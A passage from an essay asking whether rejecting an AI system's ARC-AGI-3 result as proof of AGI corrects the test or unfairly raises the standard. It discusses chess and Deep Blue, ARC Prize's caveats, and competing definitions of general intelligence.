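Whether such a change is fair depends on what changed. Suppose a learner driver passes her test, and the examiner then discovers that she had memorised the route. If he asks her to drive through another part of town, which most licensed drivers could do, he is correcting the test, because he still wants to know whether she can drive. If he tells her she must now win a rally, he has raised the standard to one that most licensed drivers couldn't meet.

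When people dropped chess as a test of intelligence, they were correcting the test, because Deep Blue's narrowness gave them a reason independent of its win. Nobody has yet shown a similar reason to reject the ARC-AGI-3 games as a test of Astra. ARC Prize says the games cover too little to establish that Astra is AGI, but it doesn't say they measured the wrong thing. It had warned when it launched the games that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't invent this limit after Astra's result.

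ARC Prize's next test could be different, because the organization is considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build better AI systems. Both are worth measuring, but hardly anyone can improve an AI system, so making this ability a condition of general intelligence would set a standard that almost no one meets. Testing ordinary adults against Marcus's ten criteria would also settle Forrester's complaint about him. If they couldn't meet most of the criteria, then a machine's failure to meet them doesn't show that it is less generally intelligent than people are.

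Standards can also be lowered. In their letter, Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that people who claim AGI has arrived have weakened a definition that was stable for years, by replacing flexibility in new situations with benchmark scores or economically useful work. This is a fair description of some recent claims, but the earlier definition was less settled than they suggest. When Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, he already had industrial and military work in mind. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also criticise definitions based on behaviour while citing Legg and Hutter in support, although Legg and Hutter's formula measures only how much reward an agent's actions earn.

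Walsh's prediction avoids both kinds of movement, because an eight-year-old's abilities stay much the same from year to year. If somebody finds a simple task that children can do and Astra can't, it will still matter which task it is. Failing to think of asking a neighbour for a pump would be good evidence for step 5, whereas failing to tie a shoelace for lack of hands would be irrelevant to it.
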